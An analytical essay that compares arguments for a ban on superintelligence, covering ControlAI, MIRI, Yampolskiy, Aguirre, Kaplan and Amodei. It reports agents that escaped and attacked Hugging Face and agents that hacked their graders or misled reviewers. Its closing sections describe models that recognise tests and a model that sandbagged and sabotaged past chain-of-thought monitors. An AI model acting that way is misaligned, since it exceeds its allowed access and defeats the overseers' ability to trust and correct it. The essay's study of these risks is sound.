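Governments plan their defence on the assumption that people control the most dangerous weapons. A nuclear missile goes where its owners send it, so an enemy can deter the owners by threatening to retaliate. Miotti says in his Persuasion essay that superintelligence would break this assumption because it would pursue objectives of its own. He calls it the ultimate *principal-agent problem*, the economists' term for what can go wrong when someone appointed to act for others has different aims. Browne, the former defence secretary, also compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons in his RUSI commentary, writing that it could improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown, none of which a nuclear weapon can do.

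Miotti thinks the American government has noticed only part of the danger. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it was so good at cyberattacks, and the head of the National Security Agency confirmed that Mythos had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. The Trump administration then set up voluntary reviews of new models, and later used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos and a scaled-back version, Fable 5. These measures suit a weapon that the wrong people might obtain, but Miotti argues in *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* that AI systems themselves are now becoming threats, "not just humans".

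If nobody could control a superintelligence, no government would gain by building one, even to beat an enemy. A country could ban it at home without giving up any usable military strength, and would protect itself by stopping others from building it. Miotti proposes that countries do both, using export controls, sanctions and intelligence sharing to deter others. He wrote for LBC that this would take a coalition of strong countries, starting with bilateral agreements, rather than a global regulator.

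The argument that a government shouldn't build superintelligence itself depends entirely on the premise that it couldn't control it. A superintelligence that obeyed its owners would be the most powerful weapon in history, and governments would have strong reason to want it. A government that believed a rival was about to build one might try to build it first, even if it thought it had only a 50% chance of keeping control. The argument for stopping other countries is stronger, because a rival's superintelligence would be a threat whether or not the rival controlled it. But if governments accept only this argument, each will oppose the others' superintelligence while building its own, and the result will be an arms race.

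Miotti answers that no technical solution is in sight. He quotes Amodei's estimate that people understand maybe 3% of what happens inside AI models. He adds that even if a brilliant scientist found a solution, nothing would stop another company or country from building a superintelligence without it. So the main premise of the security case comes from the debate about alignment, but the case requires only the modest version of that premise, that nobody now knows how to control a superintelligence.

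Miotti also points out that people once thought nuclear non-proliferation was hopeless, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. This is encouraging for diplomacy, but the parallel isn't close. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the world has survived because they haven't used them. If Miotti is right, a ban on superintelligence would have to keep every country from building one.

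ControlAI's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. Countries would first pass laws and create institutions meant to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international bodies to keep rivalries and rogue developers from undoing the ban. Finally, researchers would work out how to measure intelligence and design AI that is safe from the start, as the basis for "transformative AI under human control". The security argument therefore doesn't commit ControlAI to giving up advanced AI for good. But Miotti warns that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. A 20-year ban would have to slow those improvements too, or include some other way to detect cheating.

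### The case in Westminster

Sobel wrote *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* for PoliticsHome shortly before he introduced his bill. He calls superintelligence "a threat actor in its own right", a term that security officials normally use for hostile states and criminal hackers. Like MIRI, he limits the claim to systems built with anything resembling today's methods. He also quotes Geoffrey Irving, until recently the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligence *yet*. Sobel admits that his bill may not produce an international agreement by itself, and wants Britain to take up the subject when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

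Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former minister (not the Tam Hunt who writes with Yampolskiy), made a more cautious case in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* in February 2026. He cites the head of MI5, who is concerned about future AI systems that might evade human control, and an AI Security Institute report that describes irreversible loss of control as a worst case. Neither MI5's head nor the institute says that loss of control is likely. Their statements support treating it as a serious risk, while Sobel predicts flatly that nobody will control a superintelligence once it exists.

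Hunt also admits that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage from superintelligence, which Miotti's slogan about no country having an interest leaves out. But he writes that they could lose control of their own armed forces' systems as they build more AI into them. A government has to weigh the possible advantage against that risk, and governments that are more confident in their engineers will weigh them differently.

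Hunt argues that agreement is possible, citing the nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of the world's countries have ratified. He also says Britain has regulated powerful technologies before they fully materialised, citing its rules on in vitro fertilisation in the 1990s. But the first IVF baby was born in England in 1978, so Parliament had more than a decade of experience to learn from, which people who want to ban superintelligence can't count on.

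Security arguments may still help the campaign. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that policymakers accept economic costs more readily, and trust voluntary commitments less, once they see a technology as a security matter. That seems right, but defence ministries also acquire weapons, and an official convinced that superintelligence could overpower any state may conclude that his own state should get it first.

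### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Hunt assures his readers that Britain doesn't have to sacrifice growth, because it can restrict the most powerful models and let useful applications flourish. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, explains in much more detail where the line might go. He treats AGI as the combination of three properties:

- *Autonomy* is the ability to act with little outside direction or oversight.
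- *Generality* is breadth, including the ability to adapt to new kinds of task.
- *Intelligence* is competence at cognitive tasks.

Many useful systems have one or two of these. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can, but it can't do anything else. A self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. The chatbots of early 2025 could discuss almost anything, but they mostly waited for instructions and needed a person to check the results.

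Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the best humans, partly because such a system is hard to predict. A chess program makes moves that nobody foresees, but it only plays chess. A general system can surprise people in what *kinds* of things it does. If it is also autonomous, it may act before anyone has examined the unexpected behavior, and if it is also more intelligent than its overseers, they may not be able to understand or reverse what it has done.

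The other reason is that humans are so effective because they combine these three properties, so a machine with all three could replace people wholesale. Aguirre says companies are racing to capture a share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human labour. Like the consent argument for the 2025 statement, this worry would remain even if researchers solved alignment, but Miotti's argument would be much weaker when applied to a country that could reliably control its own system.

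Aguirre would also stop earlier than Miotti. He defines full AGI as a system that can do essentially every human cognitive task at least as well as top experts, and he reserves "superintelligence" for anything beyond that. He wants governments to prevent both. He wants companies to build *Tool AI* instead, systems that can be very capable but that engineers keep under human control and prevent from combining all three properties. He leaves open that humanity might eventually choose to build something more powerful.

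Aguirre answers people who say a ban would forfeit the benefits of AI by arguing that most of those benefits don't need AGI. Tools can help with cures, cheap energy and better schools. AlphaFold is good evidence for this, since it is a narrow system that made enormous progress on a problem biologists had worked on for half a century. But predicting a protein's shape is a well-defined task with a right answer, which Aguirre himself explains is the kind narrow AI does best. Finding a cure also means choosing what to study, running trials and changing course over many years. Scientists with good tools could do all this, though perhaps more slowly than a machine that worked day and night without them. Aguirre shows that a ban would give up much less than its critics fear, though it might delay some cures.

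It may also be hard to keep a tool from becoming an AGI. Aguirre describes how developers make a model more capable by letting it search the web, run programs or work with copies of itself, and the same additions can turn an assistant into an agent. When he wrote in March 2025, autonomy lagged behind the other two properties. In July 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, for days before anyone but Hugging Face noticed. Companies would have to limit autonomy on purpose, even while customers offered to pay for more of it. And if MIRI is right that a machine can't run a long project without persistently pursuing goals, no tool can run one alone, a loss Aguirre would accept.

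### Kaplan's reply to Miotti

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford about the social and economic impact of AI, answered Miotti in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in July 2026. He wants governments to regulate AI, but he thinks the case for a ban depends on three false ideas.

He denies that intelligence is a quantity in which machines can overtake people. He says the word loosely covers many different abilities, and a machine that passes the bar exam may be useless as a lawyer. Aguirre agrees with much of this. He writes that there is no single human level and that an AI can be far ahead in some abilities and behind in others, so he defines AGI by the tasks it can do. ControlAI doesn't need a scale of intelligence either, because it defines superintelligence by what it could do to a state. A machine that could defeat an army would be dangerous even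 if it lacked other human abilities.

Kaplan also rejects the idea that AI could improve itself without limit. He argues that computers have been translating programs into other programs for decades, and that every process of improvement eventually levels off. He imagines a web browser that takes ten seconds to fetch a page, then one second, then a tenth of a second, but can never fetch the page before you ask for it. Kaplan is right that there is a limit, but his browser becomes a hundred times faster before it gets near it. Miotti's argument depends on whether AI levels off before it could overpower a government, and the browser example is no evidence either way.

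Statements from the industry since then suggest that self-improvement is further along than Kaplan allowed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Amodei and Wang were both asking their own industry to change course, so their statements are harder to dismiss as publicity than the excitement over Mythos, which Kaplan considers free publicity for Anthropic before it sells shares.

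Kaplan's third and most important claim is that computers have no goals except the ones people give them, so a superintelligence would wait for input. He sees the attack on Hugging Face as confirmation, since OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and told the system to pursue advanced exploits. After escaping, the system finished its task and reported the results.

Aguirre had already called the claim that AI can't have its own goals "absolute nonsense", because it is easy to produce systems that develop goals nobody gave them. ControlAI could also accept Kaplan's account of the incident and still be worried. The system attacked Hugging Face without being told to, because the attack helped with its task. MIRI expects dangerous behaviour to arise this way, without any machine becoming conscious or resenting its makers. Kaplan was writing the day after the news broke. Amodei, who had seen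 an investigation by the evaluation group METR, describes agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them.

Kaplan says an AI that departs from its instructions has a bug, not a goal of its own. But a bug in a system that can overpower governments is what Miotti fears. Calling the problem a bug makes it sound easier to fix, which it would be if people could find it beforehand or survive it. Kaplan also thinks AI has become easier to understand because users can read a chatbot's reasoning as it works. But that text is another output of the same network and may leave out what a safety inspector most needs to know.

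### What the ban would cost

Kaplan also objects that a ban might deprive us of tools we need to survive. He argues that AI could help someone design a deadly virus, but could also help design a vaccine against every such virus. He says it could also help protect us from asteroids, climate change and the collapse of food supplies. More than a million people die in road accidents every year, and he expects self-driving vehicles to cut that number by 80 to 90%.

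Aguirre can easily answer most of these examples, because a car needs autonomy but not generality, and a program that designs vaccines needs neither. Kaplan reports that researchers all over Stanford say AI is transforming their fields, thanks to "merely the current early wave of AI systems", which supports Aguirre's position. If present systems can do that much, people could still expect large benefits from AI under a ban on superintelligence. Asteroid defense is a weak reason to build a superintelligence that might kill everyone, since an impact like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs happens perhaps once in a hundred million years.

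So Kaplan's argument also depends on his claim that nobody can ban superintelligence without banning useful AI as well. He says no test separates superintelligent systems from current ones, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that doesn't, so an effective ban would have to stop all related work and take the leading models off the market. Satellites can find large data centres, as Miotti proposes, but they can't show whether the computers inside are training an AI or processing Amazon orders.

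This is the strongest part of Kaplan's reply, and Miotti's assurance that other AI development would continue doesn't answer it. Aguirre's three properties only partly answer it, because each is a matter of degree. But Kaplan has a similar problem. He wants regulators to monitor, test and approve "at least the more powerful" systems, and they would need a way to tell which ones those are. A badly placed threshold does less harm in a licensing system than in a ban, because a company wrongly caught by it can still apply for approval. But licensing is less effective if, as Scher and colleagues object, inspectors can't recognise a dangerous system.

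### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei published his proposal for pacing in September 2026, arguing that AI's growing role in building new AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

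His plan has three steps, none of which means halting training or technical progress. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law prevented such agreements. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

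Amodei says a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to scheme or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight, and believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for interpretability, testing and running the laboratories more carefully.

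Whether Miotti is right that slowing down "would do nothing" about the threat of extinction depends on how long alignment will take. Suppose superintelligence is three years away and pacing adds another two. If researchers need four years to solve alignment, the delay could save everyone. If they need thirty, they will be 25 years short instead of 27. Miotti is nearly right if the work takes several generations, as MIRI can imagine, but quite wrong if Amodei's view is correct. Some of Amodei's staff are less confident than he is. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, Common Dreams reported.

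The gold mine also supports Miotti's case better than Amodei's, because researchers could keep studying current models during a ban. Amodei therefore needs other reasons not to stop, which he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

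Miotti and Amodei disagree about China because they disagree about whether people can control a superintelligence. If people can, it matters enormously who gets one first, but if they can't, the winner of the race dies with everyone else. Both want to use the West's hold over advanced chips, Amodei to keep China behind and Miotti to check that nobody cheats on a ban. If the Chinese government saw Amodei's policy in action, it might not believe in Miotti's.

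Amodei is right that a worldwide ban would be very hard to achieve, although his own third step also needs rival governments to cooperate. His plan has the advantage that one company can begin it alone. Its weakness is that it leaves the burden of proof on those who want to stop development, which Miotti's ban would shift to developers.

Aguirre's position is between theirs. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomes the calls for pacing but wants governments to require a licence before companies develop or release a system, and to halt work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In November Amodei moved partway towards this position by proposing legal speed limits to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement. They still disagree about whether AI should be allowed to do part of that work, as it already does at Anthropic.

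## Which premises the arguments share

MIRI, Yampolskiy, the signatories of the 2025 statement and ControlAI all want governments to forbid superintelligence, but they don't rely on the same beliefs. The table compares them on seven premises. *Required* means the case for a ban loses most of its force without the premise. *Accepted* means the people making the case believe or have endorsed the premise, but their case doesn't need it. *Silent* means they take no position on it when making their case, and *denied* means they reject it.

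| Premise | MIRI | Yampolskiy | 2025 statement | ControlAI's security case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence may come soon | Required: it would arrive before anyone solves alignment | Silent: people will face the hardest case "eventually" | Accepted: companies aim to build it within a decade | Accepted: Miotti thinks the danger is close |
| Nobody can control it now | Required: researchers are "nowhere near" giving it chosen goals | Required: this follows from the premise below | Accepted: there is no scientific consensus that anyone can | Required: no technical solution is in sight |
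| Nobody ever could | Denied: safe designs should exist "in principle" | Required: the control problem is "not solvable" | Silent: signatories disagree | Silent: the long-term plan is AI under human control, which may not include superintelligence |
| Failure would be irreversible | Required: nobody could learn from a fatal error | Required: less than 100% safety is too little when humanity could die out | Accepted: extinction is one of the listed worries | Required: a state that an AI has overpowered cannot put things right |
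| Builders bear the burden of proof | Accepted: nobody should build it without a scientific consensus | Accepted: builders should first show that control is possible | Required: the ban holds until scientists agree | Accepted: the ban would put the burden on developers |
| Public consent is needed | Silent: Soares rejects it, while Bourgon endorsed a declaration that asks for it | Accepted: he endorsed a declaration that asks for it | Required: "strong public buy-in" | Silent: the case concerns threats to states |
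| One country's ban is not enough | Required: the US and a few allies "will not suffice" | Silent: he defines the problem for humanity as a whole | Silent: the text names no country | Required: a rival could still build one |

The arguments come closest to sharing the premise that nobody can control a superintelligence now, but the statement relies on a weaker version of it. Hardin reports a warning from leading AI experts that nobody knows how to control one, while the sentence that people signed requires only that scientists have not yet agreed that somebody can. If a company had secretly found a reliable method, MIRI would be wrong about that company, but the prohibition would still apply to it until it had convinced other scientists.

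Only MIRI's argument depends on superintelligence coming soon, because it compares the time left before superintelligence with the time needed to solve alignment. In *The Problem*, MIRI says alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. It is also reluctant to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. If both estimates are right, such AI will arrive long before alignment is solved. Yampolskiy doesn't make this comparison because he expects alignment never to be solved.

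Only some versions of MIRI's argument depend on who bears the burden of proof. In the long version, MIRI argues directly that extinction is the expected result, so it doesn't have to presume danger until somebody proves safety. Scher and colleagues claim only that success at alignment is "far from guaranteed". They say this is enough to motivate their treaty, but it is enough only if the people who want to take the risk must justify it.

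MIRI is the most specific about why one country's ban would fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier research paper compares four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. MIRI thinks the only one that avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe is for humanity to build the means to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably use them for a long halt.

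### Taking the premises away

If researchers learned to align a superintelligence, MIRI would have no reason to continue the halt, which it wants only until then. Yampolskiy would probably have to give up his main claim. ControlAI could no longer tell a government that its own superintelligence would overpower it, though ControlAI could still warn about a rival's. The argument from consent would still hold.

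A formal definition of alignment helps to explain why. Yampolskiy quotes it from a researcher named Worley. Let A be an AI, H a human, and X a set of things they could choose between. Let U_A and U_H be functions that score how much A and H like each choice. Then A is aligned with H over X if, for every x and y in X,

U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

Under this definition, A likes y at least as much as x whenever H does. But H can be anyone, so an AI that shared the preferences of a dictator, or of one company's largest shareholder, would satisfy it. Letting H stand for all of humanity doesn't solve this problem because, as Worley points out, humanity may not have consistent preferences. Someone still has to choose whose preferences count, and the people who would live with the result can reasonably ask for a say.

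Solving alignment also wouldn't make everyone use the solution. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that one careful developer with a safe AI would not stop a careless one from destroying the world six months later. He therefore thought that the first aligned AI would have to perform a *pivotal act*, something drastic enough to keep anyone else from building an unaligned one. His example, which he says he doesn't advocate, is burning all the GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. A worldwide law that let only approved developers build superintelligence could serve the same purpose less violently. So even a MIRI supporter who was convinced that alignment was solved would have a reason to keep some of a ban's enforcement mechanisms.

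If somebody showed that a controllable superintelligence could exist, but not how to build one, the impossibility argument would fail. MIRI's case would be unaffected, since MIRI already believes that one could exist. ControlAI could also keep its argument, because governments would still have no method they could use. Yampolskiy would lose his case for a permanent ban, but he could still say that builders had not shown that their own system was controllable. That position would be hard to distinguish from the statement's first condition.

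MIRI's case would weaken most if people could recover from failures. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that practically all of the real danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. If people could go back four years each time an AI destroyed everything, he says, they would know within a century which ideas worked. If people could survive the failures, Leike's plan to correct each generation of models before building the next would be ordinary engineering.

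If people could survive such failures, Yampolskiy's case for a ban would be weakened less than MIRI's. He would no longer have a good reason to reject a system that was 99% safe, but his theorems would still hold, and an uncontrollable system would keep failing however often people repaired it. On MIRI's view, every failure that people survived would bring them closer to a solution.

Yudkowsky describes two handicaps, a time limit and a lack of retries, and writes that either alone would be "terrifically humanity-threatening" by historical standards. A successful halt would remove only the time limit. The lack of retries would remain, so by his account the problem would still be terrifying, though no longer almost hopeless.

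If superintelligence were a century away, the generations of researchers MIRI describes might have enough time without a halt. The other arguments would be just as sound, though less urgent. Scher and colleagues still give a reason to agree on a ban early. The longer governments wait, the more likely it is that AI chips will spread and that more suppliers will be able to make them. Either would make cheating harder to detect.

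Without the burden-of-proof premise, supporters of the statement would need evidence of danger from MIRI or Yampolskiy, because the statement gives none. Dropping public consent would change the statement less. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opens by describing the demand with only the safety condition, and the demand still makes sense. The premise about other countries affects only what kind of ban would work. If only one country could build a superintelligence, the reasons for a ban would be just as strong and much easier to act on.

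MIRI also proposes an "off switch", which needs fewer premises than any ban. The off switch consists of the tracking systems, plans and chain of command that governments would need to shut down frontier AI projects. MIRI hopes it will get wider support because the same preparations would help in smaller accidents. *The Problem* gives the example of AIs that get stuck in loops with one another and slow the internet with their traffic. A person who rejected every premise in the table could still want an off switch for that kind of accident.

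### Unsolved, unproven and unsolvable

Much of the disagreement is over three words that are easy to confuse. A problem is *unsolved* if nobody has a method that works, as with a disease that has no effective treatment. A method is *unproven* if nobody has shown that it works, as with a new drug that might cure the disease but is still in trials. A problem is *unsolvable* if no method could ever work, as with building a perpetual motion machine.

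MIRI argues that alignment is unsolved and will remain so for too long. The statement's first condition requires only that safety is unproven. Yampolskiy argues that control is unsolvable, which implies that it is unsolved, but MIRI's premise allows for a solution that nobody has found yet.

In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky (2008) notes that people use "impossible" to mean either that there is a mathematical proof of impossibility from stated axioms or only that "I can't see any way to do that." He admits that he had always used the word in the second sense. He had once ignored the problem of making AI friendly because it seemed obviously impossible, but later came to think of it as merely extremely difficult.

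The essay also suggests a way to tell the two senses apart. People can prove that no collection of gears will make a perpetual motion machine because they understand gears. People who are confused about a subject also can't find a solution, but their failure is evidence about their confusion, not about the problem. A commenter gave the example of public-key encryption, which lets everyone see how you encrypt a message without letting them read it. It sounds impossible but is now in everyday use.

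Yampolskiy quotes the two senses in his paper. He has proofs that perfect checking and prediction are impossible, but his broader claim that no adequate method exists mostly means that nobody knows of one.

MIRI's belief that solutions exist has a similar weakness. *what do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle*, a post on LessWrong, takes "solvable in principle" to mean that a solution exists in the space of possible mathematical things, whether or not humans can find it. The post criticizes researchers for usually asserting this confidently in one sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy. Yudkowsky's textbook from the future is an analogy of this kind. It vividly expresses his belief that simple solutions exist, but it isn't evidence that they do. MIRI's case for a halt doesn't depend on this belief, because MIRI would want a halt either way.

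MIRI and Yampolskiy could both be right, because they set different tasks. In *Resources for Chapter 10*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares define alignment as reliably getting useful work from a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. Yampolskiy asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". A superintelligence that ran the world kindly but took no orders would fail Yampolskiy's test but pass the one in *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky writes that if there are any survivors, you solved alignment.

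Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy also seem to disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Yudkowsky thinks it disrespectful to human ingenuity to call a problem unsolvable before looking at it closely, while Yampolskiy wants researchers to show that a problem is solvable before they invest in it. Yampolskiy's rule seems too strict for research, since people often learn whether a problem is solvable by trying to solve it. It is much more reasonable as a rule for building superintelligence, because building it without knowing that the problem is solvable would risk everyone's life.

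A solvable problem may also stay unsolved because people don't work on it hard enough. Leike is far more hopeful than MIRI, but Transformer quotes him as saying, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." The same article reports safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with the political will for international coordination and a large investment in safety. Yudkowsky's pessimism is partly about effort too. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book for Lawfare, recalls a post from April Fool's Day 2022 in which Yudkowsky wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". People could prove that forecast wrong by trying harder.

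### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers make the differences clearer. Suppose that a proposed method of alignment has a 20% chance of working before anyone reviews it. Reviewers accept 95% of the methods that work, but they also wrongly accept 10% of the methods that fail. Out of 1,000 such methods, 200 work, and the reviewers accept 190 of them. The other 800 fail, and the reviewers accept 80 of those. The chance that an accepted method works is therefore

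190 / (190 + 80) ≈ 70%.

So a method approved by reviewers who judge at least nine methods in ten correctly still has a 30% chance of failing. To raise its chance of working from 70% to 99%, the reviewers could wrongly accept only about 0.24% of the failing methods, or roughly 2 of the 800. Recognising all 200 methods that work would raise the chance only to 71%, because the reviewers would still accept 80 that fail.

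MIRI worries that a crash programme would approve bad proposals. When most proposals are bad, even a small tendency to approve them does great damage. MIRI might also think that fewer than 20% of methods would work. If only 1% did, the same reviewers would accept 9 or 10 good methods and 99 bad ones, so an accepted method would work about 9% of the time.

Reviewing each method more than once helps much less if the reviewers make the same mistakes. If three groups with these error rates reviewed each method and their mistakes were independent, a method that all three accepted would work about 99.5% of the time. But the alchemists in Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison had the same false ideas about matter, so asking a second alchemist to check the first one's recipe would have achieved very little. Answering MIRI on this point requires showing that alignment researchers don't all share the same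 blind spots.

If Yampolskiy's impossibility argument is right, the 20% should be zero, and every method that reviewers accept will fail, however careful they are. But he told Tam Hunt that there is a 1% or 2% chance of a controllable AI, and with any figure above zero, a strict enough review could in theory pick out a method that works. He would then have to argue, like MIRI, that no actual review is strict enough.

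The statement requires scientists in general to agree that a method will work before the prohibition is lifted. A company could correctly conclude that its own method was 99% likely to work, and the prohibition would still apply. The calculation doesn't include public buy-in, because a method can work perfectly and still serve a purpose that most people reject.

The calculation also leaves open how likely a method must be to work. If a failed method kills everyone, the one in the example carries a 30% risk of extinction. Yudkowsky would have accepted that risk by the standard he set in 2022, while Scher and colleagues consider even 10% unacceptable. He saw no way to stop AI development at the time, so he was comparing the risk with almost certain death, whereas Scher and colleagues compare it with a halt. A 30% risk is a terrible gamble if a halt is possible, but it might be the best anyone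 could get if not.

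## Whether success with weaker systems would count as evidence

The reviewers in that calculation would have to judge a method mostly by how it worked on weaker systems, since there is no superintelligence to test it on. A long enough record of good results on today's models could justify ending a ban if such results carry over to superintelligence, but otherwise only a theory or a proof could.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. He means that as systems get smarter, they face situations less and less like their training, where developers can't be sure how they will act. He writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of this and probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He thinks that, for now, the ability to test alignment methods arguably matters even more than the methods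 themselves.

MIRI also uses evidence from current models, but mainly their failures. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still easily get models to produce outputs that developers try to prevent, and that models lie and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. They argue that a field that can't solve these far easier problems is unlikely to align a superintelligence.

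It may seem unfair to count failures but not successes. Yet a student who fails arithmetic will probably fail calculus, while passing arithmetic doesn't show that she will pass calculus. Suppose you think present methods have a 10% chance of working on a superintelligence. If they would work, you expect them to pass some test on today's models 95% of the time, and if they wouldn't, 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they would work becomes

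after a pass: (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 17%

after a failure: (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 1%.

So MIRI can consistently give failures with weaker systems more weight than successes, but it can't give successes no weight at all. How much a result should change people's minds depends on how much the two sides' predictions of it differed.

### Ten faults in small models

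*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, is one of the most encouraging results so far. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do alignment research by themselves. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix ten faults, including deception, flattery and power seeking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again.

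The score was the share of the gap between the original model and perfection that a method closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that went from 40% to 70% on a benchmark would have closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each fault, and a method scored zero overall if the model's score on any one of them did not improve.

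Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The leading method for each of the ten faults also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

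As a side effect of the improvements, the models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by around 10 to 12 percentage points for half of the faults. The study's safeguard could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points.

The experiment closest to the dispute used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. People who trust step-by-step progress can treat this as a small trial of their plan. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario in which developers create AI agents as trustworthy and competent as the best humans, and those agents align a slightly more capable successor, which does the same in turn. But Opus 4.8 was only a small step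 up from Sonnet 5, from 156 to 158 on an index of general capability.

MIRI could accept all the study's measurements without changing its position, because the benchmarks measure only behaviour, which MIRI thinks reveals little about a system's goals. Chen and colleagues also limit their claim to faults that researchers can already measure. They did not test whether the improvements would survive long training on other tasks, which is where Pachocki expects trouble. He warns that a model whose thoughts seem aligned can learn to bend those thoughts to reach the goal if developers train it hard enough on very difficult objectives.

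No method closed the whole gap, so Yampolskiy, who wants complete safety, wouldn't have to change his mind either. The study is evidence against the view that AI can't contribute to alignment research at all, but MIRI claims only that an AI weak enough to trust couldn't finish that research.

Another problem with the study is that Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code and ran the final audits, so they might all have missed the same thing. The monitors flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheats re-ran a method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about what it was doing. None of this affected the reported methods, as far as the monitors could tell. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

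### Models that recognise a test

A good test score is weaker evidence if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reportedly found that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

MIRI already distrusts good behaviour under observation and would say it expected this. Those who trust step-by-step progress can answer that researchers noticed the problem and can now correct for it. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made a model better at recognising tests. Yampolskiy's argument doesn't depend on the result.

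A model can recognise a test and still behave as it usually does. So the finding doesn't show that the models were hiding anything, but it does make every good test score less informative, including the ones in Anthropic's study. Researchers can also count only the awareness they can detect, and they detect it mainly by reading the model's reasoning.

### Better behaved but harder to monitor

Current models write out a *chain of thought*, a text in which they work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish anything in this text during training, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Monitors can then read it for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls this a "new and fragile opportunity". Its authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

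Chain-of-thought monitoring has already become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that it had mostly instructed the model to evade monitoring in these tests, and that it found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, as "deeply worried" by the trend, because this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

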